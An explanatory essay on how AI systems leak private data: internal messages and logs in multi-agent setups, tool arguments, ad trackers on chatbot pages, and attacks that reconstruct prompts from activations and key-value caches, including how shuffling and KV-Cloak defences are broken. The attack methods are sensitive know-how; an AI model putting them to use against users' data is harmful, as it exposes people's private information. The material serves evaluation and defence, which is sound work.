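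Suppose a patient asks a clinic's assistant to book a follow-up visit about her epilepsy medication. A coordinating agent looks up her record and asks a scheduling agent to find a time. The scheduling agent queries an outside booking service, picks a free slot and reports back. The patient reads, "You are booked for Tuesday at 9:30."

| Channel | What it might carry | Who might read it |
|---|---|---|
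| Message between agents | Her whole record, copied as background | The clinic, and any firm that runs the second agent |
| Tool-call arguments | Her name, preferred times and reason for the visit | The booking service |
| Tool results | Free slots, perhaps her insurance details | The clinic, and the patient if the agent repeats them |
| Shared memory | Notes that remain after the booking | Agents that handle later tasks, perhaps for other people |
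| Execution trace and logs | All of the above, and often the model's reasoning | Support staff, contractors, a monitoring company |
| Final reply | Day and time | The patient |

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports a case from its audit of real healthcare systems in which a scheduling agent returned a clean confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record in a message to another agent. An evaluator who read only the final reply would find nothing wrong.

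The booking service receives whatever the agent types into its form. Ordinary apps don't show a tester what an agent entered in each field, so *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) used mock apps that record it. Across five models and 300 tasks, the agents' most persistent fault was filling in optional personal fields that the task did not require. An agent that fills in a box marked "reason for visit (optional)" would disclose the epilepsy to the booking service.

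An ordinary chat page can also send tool arguments to another company. PPC Land's *your ai chatbot may be sharing your prompts with ad networks* reports that the chatbot Genspark displayed a map by putting the user's whole prompt, "pregnancy test near me", into the URL it requested from Google Maps, even though the map needed only a place.

### What a test of the final reply misses

El Yagoubi and colleagues built the AgentLeak benchmark to measure how often private data enters such channels. It can record seven: the final output, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs, and files the agents leave behind. The main experiment covers the final output, the messages and the shared memory.

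The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, divided equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The median scenario gives the agents 29 private fields, of which the task requires three. Experts in each domain decided which fields were necessary, and any other private field that appears in a channel counts as a leak. Each of five models ran every scenario twice, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The models all date from 2024, so their leak rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

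Pairs of agents leaked private data in 27.2% of their final outputs, compared with 43.2% for single agents. But the messages between them leaked in 68.8% of runs and their shared memory in 46.7%. Splitting the work made the visible part of the system look safer while private data spread more widely inside it. (The researchers caution that the cleaner outputs may partly reflect the more structured prompts that the coordinator received.)

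In 41.7% of all runs, a message or the memory leaked but the output did not. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this figure as the proportion of violations that an output-only audit misses, but such an audit would have missed about 61% of the runs that leaked anywhere. The last column of this table gives that share for each model, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Leak in final output | Leak in messages | Clean output, internal leak | Leaking runs that pass an output audit |
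|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 51% |

The two models that leaked least in their outputs had the largest shares of hidden leaks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least by either measure, but ranking the models by their messages instead of their outputs moves GPT-4o from second place to fourth. Training a model not to leak information to users evidently doesn't prevent leaks to other agents equally well.

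Half of the scenarios have no attacker. In a quarter, a weak attacker plants instructions or false data in web pages, documents or tool responses that the agents read. In the rest, a strong attacker has compromised a tool, a software component or an agent, or is an insider with legitimate access. These levels mostly describe what the attacker can influence and don't specify which channels the attacker can see.

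The attacker made little difference. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attacker, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. Most of the leaks therefore seem to come from agents that pass on too much during ordinary work. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks, without attacks, messages leaked in only 28–35% of runs. The researchers attribute the difference to the attacks in the main experiment, but attacks can't explain it, because the rate there was 69.3% even without an attacker. A difference in the tasks is a likelier explanation.

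The exact rates also depend on a language model that looked for paraphrased disclosures. In a test, the complete detection system wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless text segments. If each clean run contained five segments and the errors were independent, the system would flag about 22% of clean runs. This makes it hard to accept the researchers' description of their rates as lower bounds. But an expert checked 100 of the detected leaks and confirmed 94, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the main result.

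El Yagoubi and colleagues checked tool inputs and logs on only 100 scenarios per model. Agents sent unnecessary private data to outside tools in 62–86% of these scenarios, depending on the model, and the logs usually contained more. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, private data reached a tool in 74% of scenarios and the logs in 85%, because the model's written reasoning included details that were not in the tool call. A contractor who can read the logs would see those details.

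Filters on the final output don't protect against any of these observers. In a separate set of scenarios without attackers, one filter cut leaks in the output from 48% to 1%, but internal leaks stayed at 31%. The researchers then built a filter for the internal channels that removed any field the receiving agent did not need. In a trial of 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

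### When an internal message counts as a leak

A critic could reasonably object that a benchmark overstates the harm if it counts a patient's record in a message as a leak, since people outside the clinic might never read that message.

AgentLeak defines exposure as the presence of sensitive data in an internal channel, and leakage as unauthorised exposure. The scheduling agent needs the patient's name and preferred times, so including them in a message is exposure but not leakage. Including her diagnosis is leakage, even if the clinic runs both agents. But El Yagoubi and colleagues also give a narrower definition, under which data leaks only when it crosses a trust boundary, for example into a log or an outside tool. A message between two of the clinic's own agents might not count as a leak under that definition. The 68.8% figure uses the broader definition.

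The researchers reply to the objection by distinguishing between policy breaches, increased risk and actual breaches of confidentiality. They claim to measure mainly policy breaches and the conditions for increased risk. They argue that unnecessary sharing may violate data-protection law, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for a task. Sharing more than necessary also creates more copies that someone could later steal, log by accident or keep for too long.

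This is a good reason to measure internal messages, but it doesn't rebut the point about harm. Information-theoretic leakage requires an observer whose guesses improve, which can't happen if nobody can read the messages. In that case, the 68.8% measures how much an observer would find if they could read them.

The trial of the internal filter shows why that quantity can still matter. At the trial's rates, 10,000 bookings would leave unnecessary private data in about 3,150 sets of internal messages and memory without the filter, and about 240 with it. The filter would also cause about 470 more bookings to fail. If the channels stay closed, those bookings fail with no benefit to confidentiality, but if a thief copies the logs, the filter has protected roughly 2,900 patients. An evaluator can't tell from the leak rate alone which outcome is more likely, and has to find out who can read the channels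 and how long the clinic keeps the contents.

### From internal use to something an attacker can see

An outsider may also be able to turn exposure into leakage by asking the right question. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, measure this step directly. They describe an agent as a pipeline:

private source → selected items → assembled prompt → result → what the attacker sees

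For the clinic, the source is the collection of patient records. The agent selects some of them, adds them to a prompt, produces a result and shows part of it. The set U of private items that the agent selects measures internal exposure, and the set V of private items that the attacker recovers measures external leakage. Extraction is complete when V contains all of U, and partial when it contains only some of it.

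The attacker has black-box access and cannot see privileged logs. They know the agent's general purpose and may also know something about how it selects records. Huang and colleagues gave the attacker 30 queries per run and repeated each run five times with five models. The ranges below span the per-model averages.

| Channel | Queries that recovered any private item | Queries that recovered every selected item |
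|---|---|---|
| Memory, in two agents | 100% | 100% |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Tool-call arguments | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool results repeated to the attacker | 37–100% | 36–100% |

Three of the five models each revealed something from the retrieved documents in 80% of queries but never all of it, so an evaluator who counted only complete extraction would conclude that they protected the documents perfectly. GPT-4o showed a similar gap for tool arguments, where 99% of queries recovered at least one item and 49% recovered everything.

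The results for tool arguments assume that the attacker can see the arguments. The booking service could see them but the patient normally couldn't, so the same agent may be safe from the patient but not from the service. The documents and tools also come from small artificial systems, each with five private items. For three models, the rate for documents was exactly 80% (24 of 30 queries) in every run, which suggests that the fixed set-up determined the result more than the models' behaviour did.

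Giving the agent more private material did not always make complete extraction easier. When MiniMax-M2.5 retrieved four documents at a time instead of two, the attacker recovered something in every query, but complete extraction fell from 21% to 6%. Part of the drop occurred because the attacker had to recover four items instead of two for the extraction to count as complete.

Huang and colleagues then removed the wording that asked the agent to reveal private items, and leaks through the tool channels fell to between 0% and 6.7%. AgentLeak found that attackers made little difference, but its main figures count data that agents pass to each other without any encouragement. Huang and colleagues count what reaches an attacker, which usually required a request. A test could therefore miss most external leakage if it used only ordinary requests, or miss that ordinary work fills the logs with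 private data if it used only hostile ones.

Exact matching also misses some leaks. The researchers read 200 outputs and found private information in 100 of them, but their automatic check had found an exact item in only 88. In the other 12, the information was reworded or shortened but still useful to an attacker.

### Trackers inside the chat page

The patient may have started by asking a public chatbot to recommend a doctor. Many chat pages contain scripts from advertising and analytics companies, and these scripts report how people use the site. They run inside her browser and can read text on the page, so encrypting or padding the traffic between her and the chatbot doesn't hide the text from them.

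*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested the websites of 42 chat platforms in May 2026, 25 of them general-purpose and 17 for education, health or legal questions. The researchers created accounts, accepted cookies, sent the same set of prompts to each type of service, and searched the outgoing traffic for the prompts and for the titles the services gave the conversations. Of the 42 platforms, 21 sent titles to third-party trackers, and nine of these also sent prompts word for word.

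Most of these leaks happen because analytics scripts send page titles, which is harmless on other websites. A shop's script might send the title "Men's running shoes" so that the shop can see which pages people visit. But a chat service often gives each conversation its own page with a title based on the user's prompt, so the same script sends something like "Dentist recommendations in Queens".

Recording network traffic shows that a title reached Google or Meta, but not how the script got it. If the tester did several things in one session, the recording may not show which of them caused the transmission. Bekos and colleagues therefore repeated the test on nine general-purpose services with VisibleV8, a version of the Chromium browser that logs the calls web scripts make to the browser. They used separate sessions for sending a prompt, opening an earlier conversation, deleting one, scrolling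 and clicking an unrelated button.

Six of the nine services leaked when the user sent a prompt, but all nine leaked when the user opened an earlier conversation. A test that only sent one prompt would have missed QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn. The results differed because, on some services, the tracker first reported the page before the title existed, then reported it again with the title when the user returned to the conversation.

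An ordinary network recorder could also have revealed these triggers through separate sessions. The browser logs additionally linked what a script read to what it sent. If a script read the page title and then sent a request containing it, the researchers inferred that the script had taken the title from the page. On eight of the nine services, at least one tracker read the title this way. Microsoft Clarity, which lets site owners replay visits, also read text throughout the page and could capture a prompt from the input box before a title existed. You.com put the prompt in the page's address, so any tracker that recorded the address would receive the prompt.

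Titling every conversation "New chat" would keep a script that reads only titles from learning what the conversation is about, but it would not stop Clarity from reading the page or You.com from putting prompts in web addresses.

Tracking companies often learned who the user was as well. Of the 21 platforms that sent titles, 19 also sent the user's email address to a third party, and at 15 the same company received both the title and the address. AI Lawyer sent both in a single request to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Some platforms sent a hash, which is a code computed from the address, but a company that already has the address can compute the same hash and match the two.

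In their summary, the researchers refer to health platforms that leaked prompts about anxiety, but their table of leaking services includes only one of the seven health services, the companion mode of iAsk. They count the main iAsk service separately, under education.

### How well the tracker results hold up

Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, found third-party trackers in all nine major chat services they examined. Bekos and colleagues had also tested all nine. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, dates Oliveira and colleagues' manuscript to 16 September 2026 and notes that its peer-review status is unclear.

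This supports the finding that chat services commonly share parts of conversations, but the two studies disagree about which ones do. Bekos and colleagues found that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok, among the nine, sent titles. The netzpolitik.org news article *KI-Chatbots schicken Inhalte aus Gesprächen an Tracking-Firmen* lists Gemini, Grok and Mistral from the September study, so only Grok appears on both lists.

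Changes over time explain some of the difference, since ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that Bekos and colleagues had found. How each study counted trackers may explain more of it. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), an April study of 20 chatbots, treated Google's own domains as part of Gemini and so found no third parties there. An evaluator should test the current version of a service and say which companies count as third parties.

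According to netzpolitik.org, Oliveira and colleagues also found that five services sent conversation addresses to third parties. Only the user could open the addresses from ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, but Grok's were public by default, as were Perplexity's for people who used it without an account. A tracker that received a public address could have read the whole conversation. Guillermo Suárez-Tangil, a co-author, said in El País' *Hay chats privados de IA en abierto por internet* (2026) that the team had no evidence of any third party doing so. Unlike a title, which a company can read as soon as it receives it, a public address reveals the conversation only if the company opens it.

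### Instruments for finding these observers

An evaluator who reads only final replies leaves out the firms behind other agents and tools, staff and contractors with access to logs, later users of shared memory, and tracking companies. The data-flow diagrams in Liao and colleagues' chatbot analysis are a good place to start, because they show each component, data store and transfer between them. The evaluator can then record what each transfer contains.

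For the clinic, this means intercepting messages and memory writes between the agents, replacing the booking service with a mock version that records every field, and collecting the logs as a support contractor would see them. The evaluator could put a distinctive false detail in the patient's record and search every channel for it, but this would find only exact copies. Such markers made up 8% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified, and recognisable formats such as card numbers made up another 10%. The rest were mostly paraphrases, and finding those takes a human reader or a language model.

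Exact searches may have missed some web leaks too. The project page for *Tracking Conversations* lists Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn as sending the full text of conversations to a Microsoft session-replay service, but Bekos and colleagues list none of them as leaking prompts. The services may have changed between the studies, or a search for the exact prompt may have failed because the tracker split or compressed the text.

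A count of the third-party domains that a browser contacts can miss some trackers. Microsoft Copilot, for example, sends data for Clarity to an address on Copilot's own domain. Even an instrumented browser can't record data that a provider forwards from its own servers. elDiarioAR's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok y Perplexity filtran datos de sus conversaciones* reports that Anthropic sent data about Claude's users to LinkedIn, TikTok, Google and eight other advertising networks this way. Finding such transfers requires records of the server's outgoing traffic, which an outside evaluator can get only from the provider. Without them, the evaluator can report which companies received data from the browser, but can't rule out that others received it too.

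## Observers of a model's internal activations

Attacks published since 2025 recover text from a model's internal activations, often word for word. These activations are numbers, typically several thousand for each token, and engineers have often assumed that they are safe to share. According to *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025), engineers believed this because searching for the matching text seemed too hard and the deeper layers of a model seemed to hold abstract concepts instead of words.

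### Who receives activations

A clinic that wants a large model to summarise a patient's notes without sending them to a cloud company can use split inference. The clinic's laptop runs the model's first few layers and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. The server never receives the text, so the clinic might tell patients that their notes stay on the premises.

In distributed inference, several owners each host some layers of a model too large for one machine, and each passes its activations to the next. According to *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025), some developers of these systems acknowledge a privacy risk but don't say how much of a prompt could leak. A firm that rents out machines can read activations from memory unless special hardware prevents it. An outside safety auditor may receive activations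 because they can show signs of factual errors or of attempts to get around a model's rules.

Other observers get the vectors from storage. A search service keeps an embedding of each document, and a busy chat service may move key-value caches to a shared pool or another machine. Anyone who can read that storage can copy the vectors.

These observers can try to recover the text in three ways, which require different access:

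| Attack | What the attacker observes | Copy of the weights? | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | An embedding, or activations from one layer | No | Activations for many texts of their own, similar to the victim's |
| Optimisation | Activations from a known layer | Yes, or a close relative | Time and memory for repeated computation |
| Token-by-token search | Activations for every position at a known layer | Yes | A model in which each position depends only on earlier text |

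### Training a decoder

In a decoder attack, the attacker feeds their own texts to the model, records the activations, and trains a second model to reconstruct the texts from the activations.

The best-known early example is *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), in which John Morris and three co-authors trained a model to reconstruct a text from its stored embedding. The model repeatedly embedded its guess, compared the result with the original embedding and corrected the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. This did not settle how much a chat model's activations reveal. The embeddings were designed to capture a passage's meaning so that a search service could find similar passages, while a chat model's activations only have to help it compute the next token.

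Dong and colleagues tested this on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with a decoder based on a model often used for translation. The table includes token F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of true tokens that the attack recovered.

| Test prompts | Average length | Recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the collection used for training | 26 tokens | 61.4% | 96.9 |
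| General requests from another collection | 89 tokens | 13.0% | 65.8 |
| Synthetic prompts | 177 tokens | 0% | 72.9 |

The longer prompts also differ more from the training data, so the table can't show whether their length or this difference made them harder to recover. In a separate test, the researchers trained a decoder on about 9,500 general requests. It recovered much of the text of long mental-health questions but produced nothing meaningful for long coding prompts, so similarity to the training data matters.

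The decoder's mistakes are hard to spot, because it writes fluent text and may leave out whole sentences. A cruder attack assigns a token to each vector separately. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes one called TokenInfer, which uses a small classifier. It works because activations from the same token tend to cluster.

### Optimising towards a matching vector

An attacker who has the weights doesn't need example texts. If ψ is the part of the model up to the observed layer and h is the observed set of activations, the attacker looks for input vectors w that minimise

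‖ψ(w) − h‖²

The attacker starts with arbitrary input vectors w, runs them through their copy of the model and measures how far the result is from h. They use calculus to work out how to change each number in w to reduce that distance, and repeat the process thousands of times. Finally, they replace each input vector with the token whose embedding is most similar.

This becomes unstable in deep layers, where a small change in the input can have an enormous calculated effect. Dong and colleagues therefore built a second version that adjusts a mixture of a few thousand fixed directions instead of the input vectors. They tested both versions on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens, using the 32-layer Llama 2 Chat. The table gives the results for whichever version recovered more prompts exactly.

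| Layer observed | Recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Deeper layers seem to offer some protection, but most of it probably comes from the weakness of the attack. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), Słowikowski and Majewski optimised inputs to match last-layer activations and recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. When they let the attack consider more candidate tokens at each position, the figure rose to 97.5%. The token-by-token search described below also works almost perfectly in deep layers.

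Optimisation can also recover long prompts. Dong and colleagues recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama 3 with a token F1 of 86.9. Typical errors replaced a word with a related one, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". With Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised for programming, the attack recovered 64% of the long prompts in one coding collection without errors.

Keeping the weights secret weakens this attack considerably. Dong and colleagues considered an attacker who targets a modified version of a public model. The attacker identifies the public model from the pattern of the target's activations, then trains a copy of it to imitate the target. For a medical version of Llama 3, the best token F1 on mental-health questions was only 43, compared with at least 95 when the attacker had the right weights. But the same attacker could instead train a decoder on activations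 for texts they chose, so a provider that withholds its weights would still need to stop outsiders from collecting those activations.

### Checking one token at a time

Because most chat models are decoder-only, the activations at each position don't depend on later tokens. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, used this property to recover prompts from activations almost perfectly.

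Suppose the clinic's prompt has 20 tokens, the vocabulary has 50,000, and the server has a copy of the model. If the server had to guess the whole prompt at once, it would face

50,000^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93

possibilities, far too many to try. But the first observed vector depends only on the first token. The server can run each of the 50,000 one-token prompts through its copy and keep the one whose vector matches. It then fixes that token, tries all 50,000 possible second tokens, and compares the results with the second observed vector. For the whole prompt, this takes at most

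20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000

guesses. At 1,000 guesses a second, the search would finish in under 17 minutes. In general, a search that would take V^N guesses for a vocabulary of V and a prompt of N tokens takes at most V × N.

The attack is faster if a language model suggests likely next tokens. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), the preprint of *Hidden No More*, these suggestions reduced the average to about 100 guesses per position. The researchers could then decode a 50-token prompt in about two minutes.

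Matches are never exact, because computers round numbers and different hardware adds them in different orders. The researchers therefore accepted any token whose vector came within a set distance of the observed one. If that distance is too large, several tokens may match. Two matches at each of 20 positions would leave 2^20, or about a million, candidate prompts.

The researchers tested 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens at six depths of two models. They recovered every prompt from Gemma 2 2B and between 99.7% and 100% of prompts from Llama 3.1 8B, with the lowest rate at layer 26 of 32. The few failures mostly involved odd formatting or accidentally repeated words, where the search accepted a likely but wrong token before it reached the right one.

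### What the injectivity theorem proves

This search depends on different prompts producing different activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that different prompts almost always do. A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Many components of a language model are not injective on their own, which is partly why people expected the whole model to lose information.

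Let r(s; θ) be the final activation vector at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. The theorem states that, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts that fit in the model's context window. It applies to decoder-only transformers with smooth activation functions, whose developers choose the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution and train for a finite number of gradient steps. The probability refers to the random starting weights. The proof goes as follows:

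1. Take two different prompts and let D(θ) be the squared distance between their last vectors. Every step of the model is analytic in the weights, a strong form of smoothness, so D is analytic too.
2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a line in a square. D is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts, for instance by making the model attend to the place where they differ.
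3. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making these two prompts collide. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same holds for all of them together.
4. A training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into one without. Training therefore doesn't create collisions either.

The theorem guarantees that two vectors differ, but sets no minimum distance between them. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 0.000001. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. Distances generally grew with depth, which suggests that deeper layers don't erase the input.

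Real models also store numbers with limited precision, which the theorem ignores. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are more possible 4,200-token prompts than that, so some of them must produce the same vector at the last position. These collisions may involve only gibberish. An attacker who has the vectors for every position can still check each token in turn.

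The reconstruction algorithm, SIPIT, needs those vectors. It works like the search by Thomas and colleagues, but comes with a proof and uses gradients to choose which tokens to try. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average, compared with over an hour when trying tokens in random order. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work.

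Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, did not stop the attack. SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from each of two models with 4-bit weights. The paper claims that quantisation more than doubled the smallest distance between prompts, but its table shows this for only one of the three models tested with 4-bit weights. An attacker with the same quantised weights can reproduce quantisation's effect on the activations. The tests don't cover a different defence, which is to round the activations before sending them.

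If the weights are unknown, the vectors still differ, but the attacker can't compute candidates to compare with them. "Invertible" in the title therefore means invertible by someone with access to both the weights and the activations. *PTP* places SIPIT outside the black-box setting because a chat user never sees the activations.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) raises another problem with the word "invertible". If the input can be any list of vectors, many inputs can produce the same output, so a search for a matching input may find one that looks nothing like the original. Language models are invertible only when the search is restricted to real text, and the paper uses "invertible" for models whose inverse can be found in practice. These shared outputs don't contradict the theorem, which is about sequences of tokens, but they may help explain why optimisation,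 which searches over arbitrary vectors, makes mistakes that token-by-token search avoids.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that systems that store or transmit activations should meet the same data-protection requirements as systems that handle prompts. That seems right for open-weight models, since anyone who obtains the activations can also download the model.

### Shuffling the numbers

Cryptographic methods let several parties compute on data without any of them seeing it, but Thomas and colleagues report in a preprint that existing methods are thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Some schemes save time by shuffling the activations into a secret order and letting one party do the slowest steps on them unencrypted. Shuffling changes only the order of these steps' results, so the scheme can restore the original order afterwards.

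The security argument relies on the number of possible orders, which for 20 vectors is 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18. But the attacker doesn't need to guess the order. Exactly one vector belongs to the first token, so they can compare each candidate token with all 20 vectors, remove the vector that matches, and look for the second token among the other 19. This requires more comparisons, but still at most a million runs of the model.

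Shuffling the numbers inside each vector doesn't help much either, because the numbers stay the same. Suppose the attacker's copy produces (0.2, −0.7, 0.5) for a candidate token and the observed vector is (0.5, 0.2, −0.7). Sorting both gives (−0.7, 0.2, 0.5), so they match. *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* (Pal, Choi and colleagues) reports near-perfect recovery against either kind of shuffling alone, and slightly less when a scheme uses both.

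Some designs shuffle the vocabulary instead, so the server doesn't know which token each number stands for. *DeepInvert* (2026) notes that an attacker can often undo this by comparing the embeddings with a public set.

*PermLLM* (2024), one of the schemes that Thomas and colleagues attacked, considers an attacker who tries every input. It responds that the user, not the model provider, receives the shuffled values, so a user who reconstructs the prompt learns only what she typed. The attack matters when another company does her part of the computation, as in the setting Thomas and colleagues study, where users lack the hardware to do it themselves.

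### Key-value caches in storage

*Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways to recover text from a copied key-value cache. An attacker who knows the weights can sometimes reverse the calculation that produced the keys and values. They can also generate caches for candidate texts and compare them with the copy, much as in token-by-token search. Or they can load the cache into the model, add an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content," and let the model write out the text.

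The same work proposed a defence, KV-Cloak, which disguises a cache before the server stores it. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, repeats the designers' claim that KV-Cloak reduces reconstructions to random noise with little overhead and almost no loss of accuracy. But Yi, Cheng and colleagues later found a way to undo the disguise, which they describe in *When Shuffling Fails* (2026).

KV-Cloak works on blocks of b tokens. If V is a table with one row of numbers per token, the server stores

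C = S P (V M + A)

M mixes the columns, A adds a marker to one row, P shuffles the rows and S mixes them. The server chooses a new P for every block but reuses M, A and S. A block of 16 tokens has 16! (about 21 trillion) possible shuffles.

Yi and colleagues assume an attacker who can send prompts and read the stored blocks. The attacker sends one token repeated many times. In the first layer, the value vector depends only on the token, so all the rows of V are identical and shuffling them changes nothing. Only the marker's position still varies, which leaves 16 possible results instead of 21 trillion. If all positions are equally likely, an attacker would see all 16 after about 54 blocks on average, which fit in a single prompt of roughly 900 tokens.

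Subtracting one result from another cancels the repeated token and leaves only terms from the marker and S. The attacker uses these differences to work out the marker and the columns of S, and then M. They can then remove the disguise from other customers' blocks and look up each row in a dictionary of first-layer vectors that they compute from the public model.

In tests on 3,000 real user prompts, the attack recovered every token in the blocks, though not their order. A language model then put the tokens in a plausible order. On a subset of 602 prompts, the reordered text had an average similarity in meaning of 0.947 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper's abstract gives the number of models as nine, but the body gives it as eleven.

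An attacker may not need to know the order of a prompt's tokens to identify private values in it. Yi and colleagues hid values such as passwords and card numbers in 100 artificial prompts, and gave the attacker 100 candidates for each. With the unordered tokens, the attacker identified the right candidate 97.5% of the time, compared with 1% by guessing.

The attack works only if the same S, M and marker protect both the attacker's blocks and the victim's. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services reuse them this way. Regularly changing the row secrets stopped the attacker from applying what they had learned to later requests. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the flaw. The count of possible shuffles was correct, but it applied to an observer who only reads blocks and cannot influence their contents.

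### Adding noise

The clinic could add random noise to its activations before sending them. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still works if the error in each vector is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors of any two candidate tokens. This limit is a poor target for a defence, because random noise may need to be much larger before the attack fails.

Suppose the vectors have 4,096 entries, every wrong token is at a distance of 1 from the right one, and the clinic adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each entry. The error has a length of about 6.4, nearly 13 times the proven limit of 0.5. But the noise is spread over thousands of directions, and only the part that points towards a wrong token can cause a mistake. For any one wrong token, the chance that this part exceeds 0.5 is less than 1 in 3 million. Even with 50,000 possible tokens,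 an attacker who picks the nearest vector would be right more than 98% of the time at each position.

Dong and colleagues tested how noise affects both their trained decoder and the usefulness of the model, Llama 3 8B. They measured usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the input embeddings lowered the exam score below 40% but hardly affected the decoder. Five times as much noise stopped the decoder, but also lowered the score to the level of random guessing.

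The researchers also set a random share of the activations to zero. When they zeroed 70% or more, the model did little better than guessing, yet the recovered text still scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity in meaning. Text can score this high with many of its tokens wrong, however. Elsewhere in the study, text with a token F1 of 43 scored 72, and text with no correct tokens scored 44.

Adding noise can provide a formal guarantee called differential privacy. With parameter ε, replacing one input with another can change the probability of any observation by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 5,000, the model lost only a little accuracy and the decoder worked as well as before. e^5,000 has more than 2,000 digits, so the guarantee at this setting allows almost anything. Stronger guarantees stopped the decoder only at noise levels that made the model nearly useless.

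The optimisation attack recovered nothing meaningful even under the weakest of these noise settings, so the decoder is the better test of this defence.

### Splitting the work and encrypting it

*Cascade* (2025), the defence that Thomas and colleagues proposed alongside their attack, gives different parties different tokens of the prompt. A party that can't see some positions can't check those tokens one at a time. If two unseen tokens come before the next visible one, the party has to try up to 50,000^3, or 125 trillion, combinations for the three. A language model could rank the likely combinations, so this number is not a proven minimum.

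The researchers report that *Cascade* resists both their own search and trained decoders, and that it is orders of magnitude faster than cryptographic methods, though they acknowledge that it gives up cryptographic guarantees for this speed. The protection also assumes that each party sees only its own share of the activations. Parties that pooled their shares could fill in what each was missing.

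Secure multi-party computation offers a stronger guarantee. According to *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), it aims to let parties who distrust each other compute a joint result while keeping their inputs private, even if some of them behave dishonestly. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without the key. Dong and colleagues consider it promising but still too slow to deploy. Either method would support the claim that the server can't read the clinic's notes, but would probably be too slow for the clinic's doctors.

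Encrypting a stored cache is far easier, because nobody has to compute on it in storage. Yi and colleagues propose VeilKV, which encrypts the private part of each cache, detects tampering, and still lets customers share the cache for public text. The server has to decrypt the cache before the model can use it, so the encryption protects the text from an attacker who can read the storage, but not from one who can read the memory of the machine that runs the model.

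## Hardware that is meant to hide computation from its operator

Apple, Meta and Google all run AI services that they promise will process a person's text without letting the machine's operator read it. This is called confidential inference, and it is meant to hide the prompt, the activations and the key-value cache. It relies on trusted execution environments, areas that a processor isolates in hardware to keep data secret while a program uses it. The operator is much harder to exclude than a customer or a network carrier because it owns the building, the machines and the network.

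### From a message to an approved machine

Summarizing a WhatsApp user's unread messages may require a larger model than her phone can run. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper the company has since updated, describes how a server can produce the summary.

The server runs its software in a confidential virtual machine. On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides the computer into several virtual machines and can read the memory of all of them. On this server, an AMD processor keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory and blocks the hypervisor from the protected pages.

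The processor also encrypts what it writes to the memory chips, using a key that never leaves the processor, so someone who tapped the chips would see encrypted data. This is called encryption of data in use, but the processor decrypts the data internally before computing with it.

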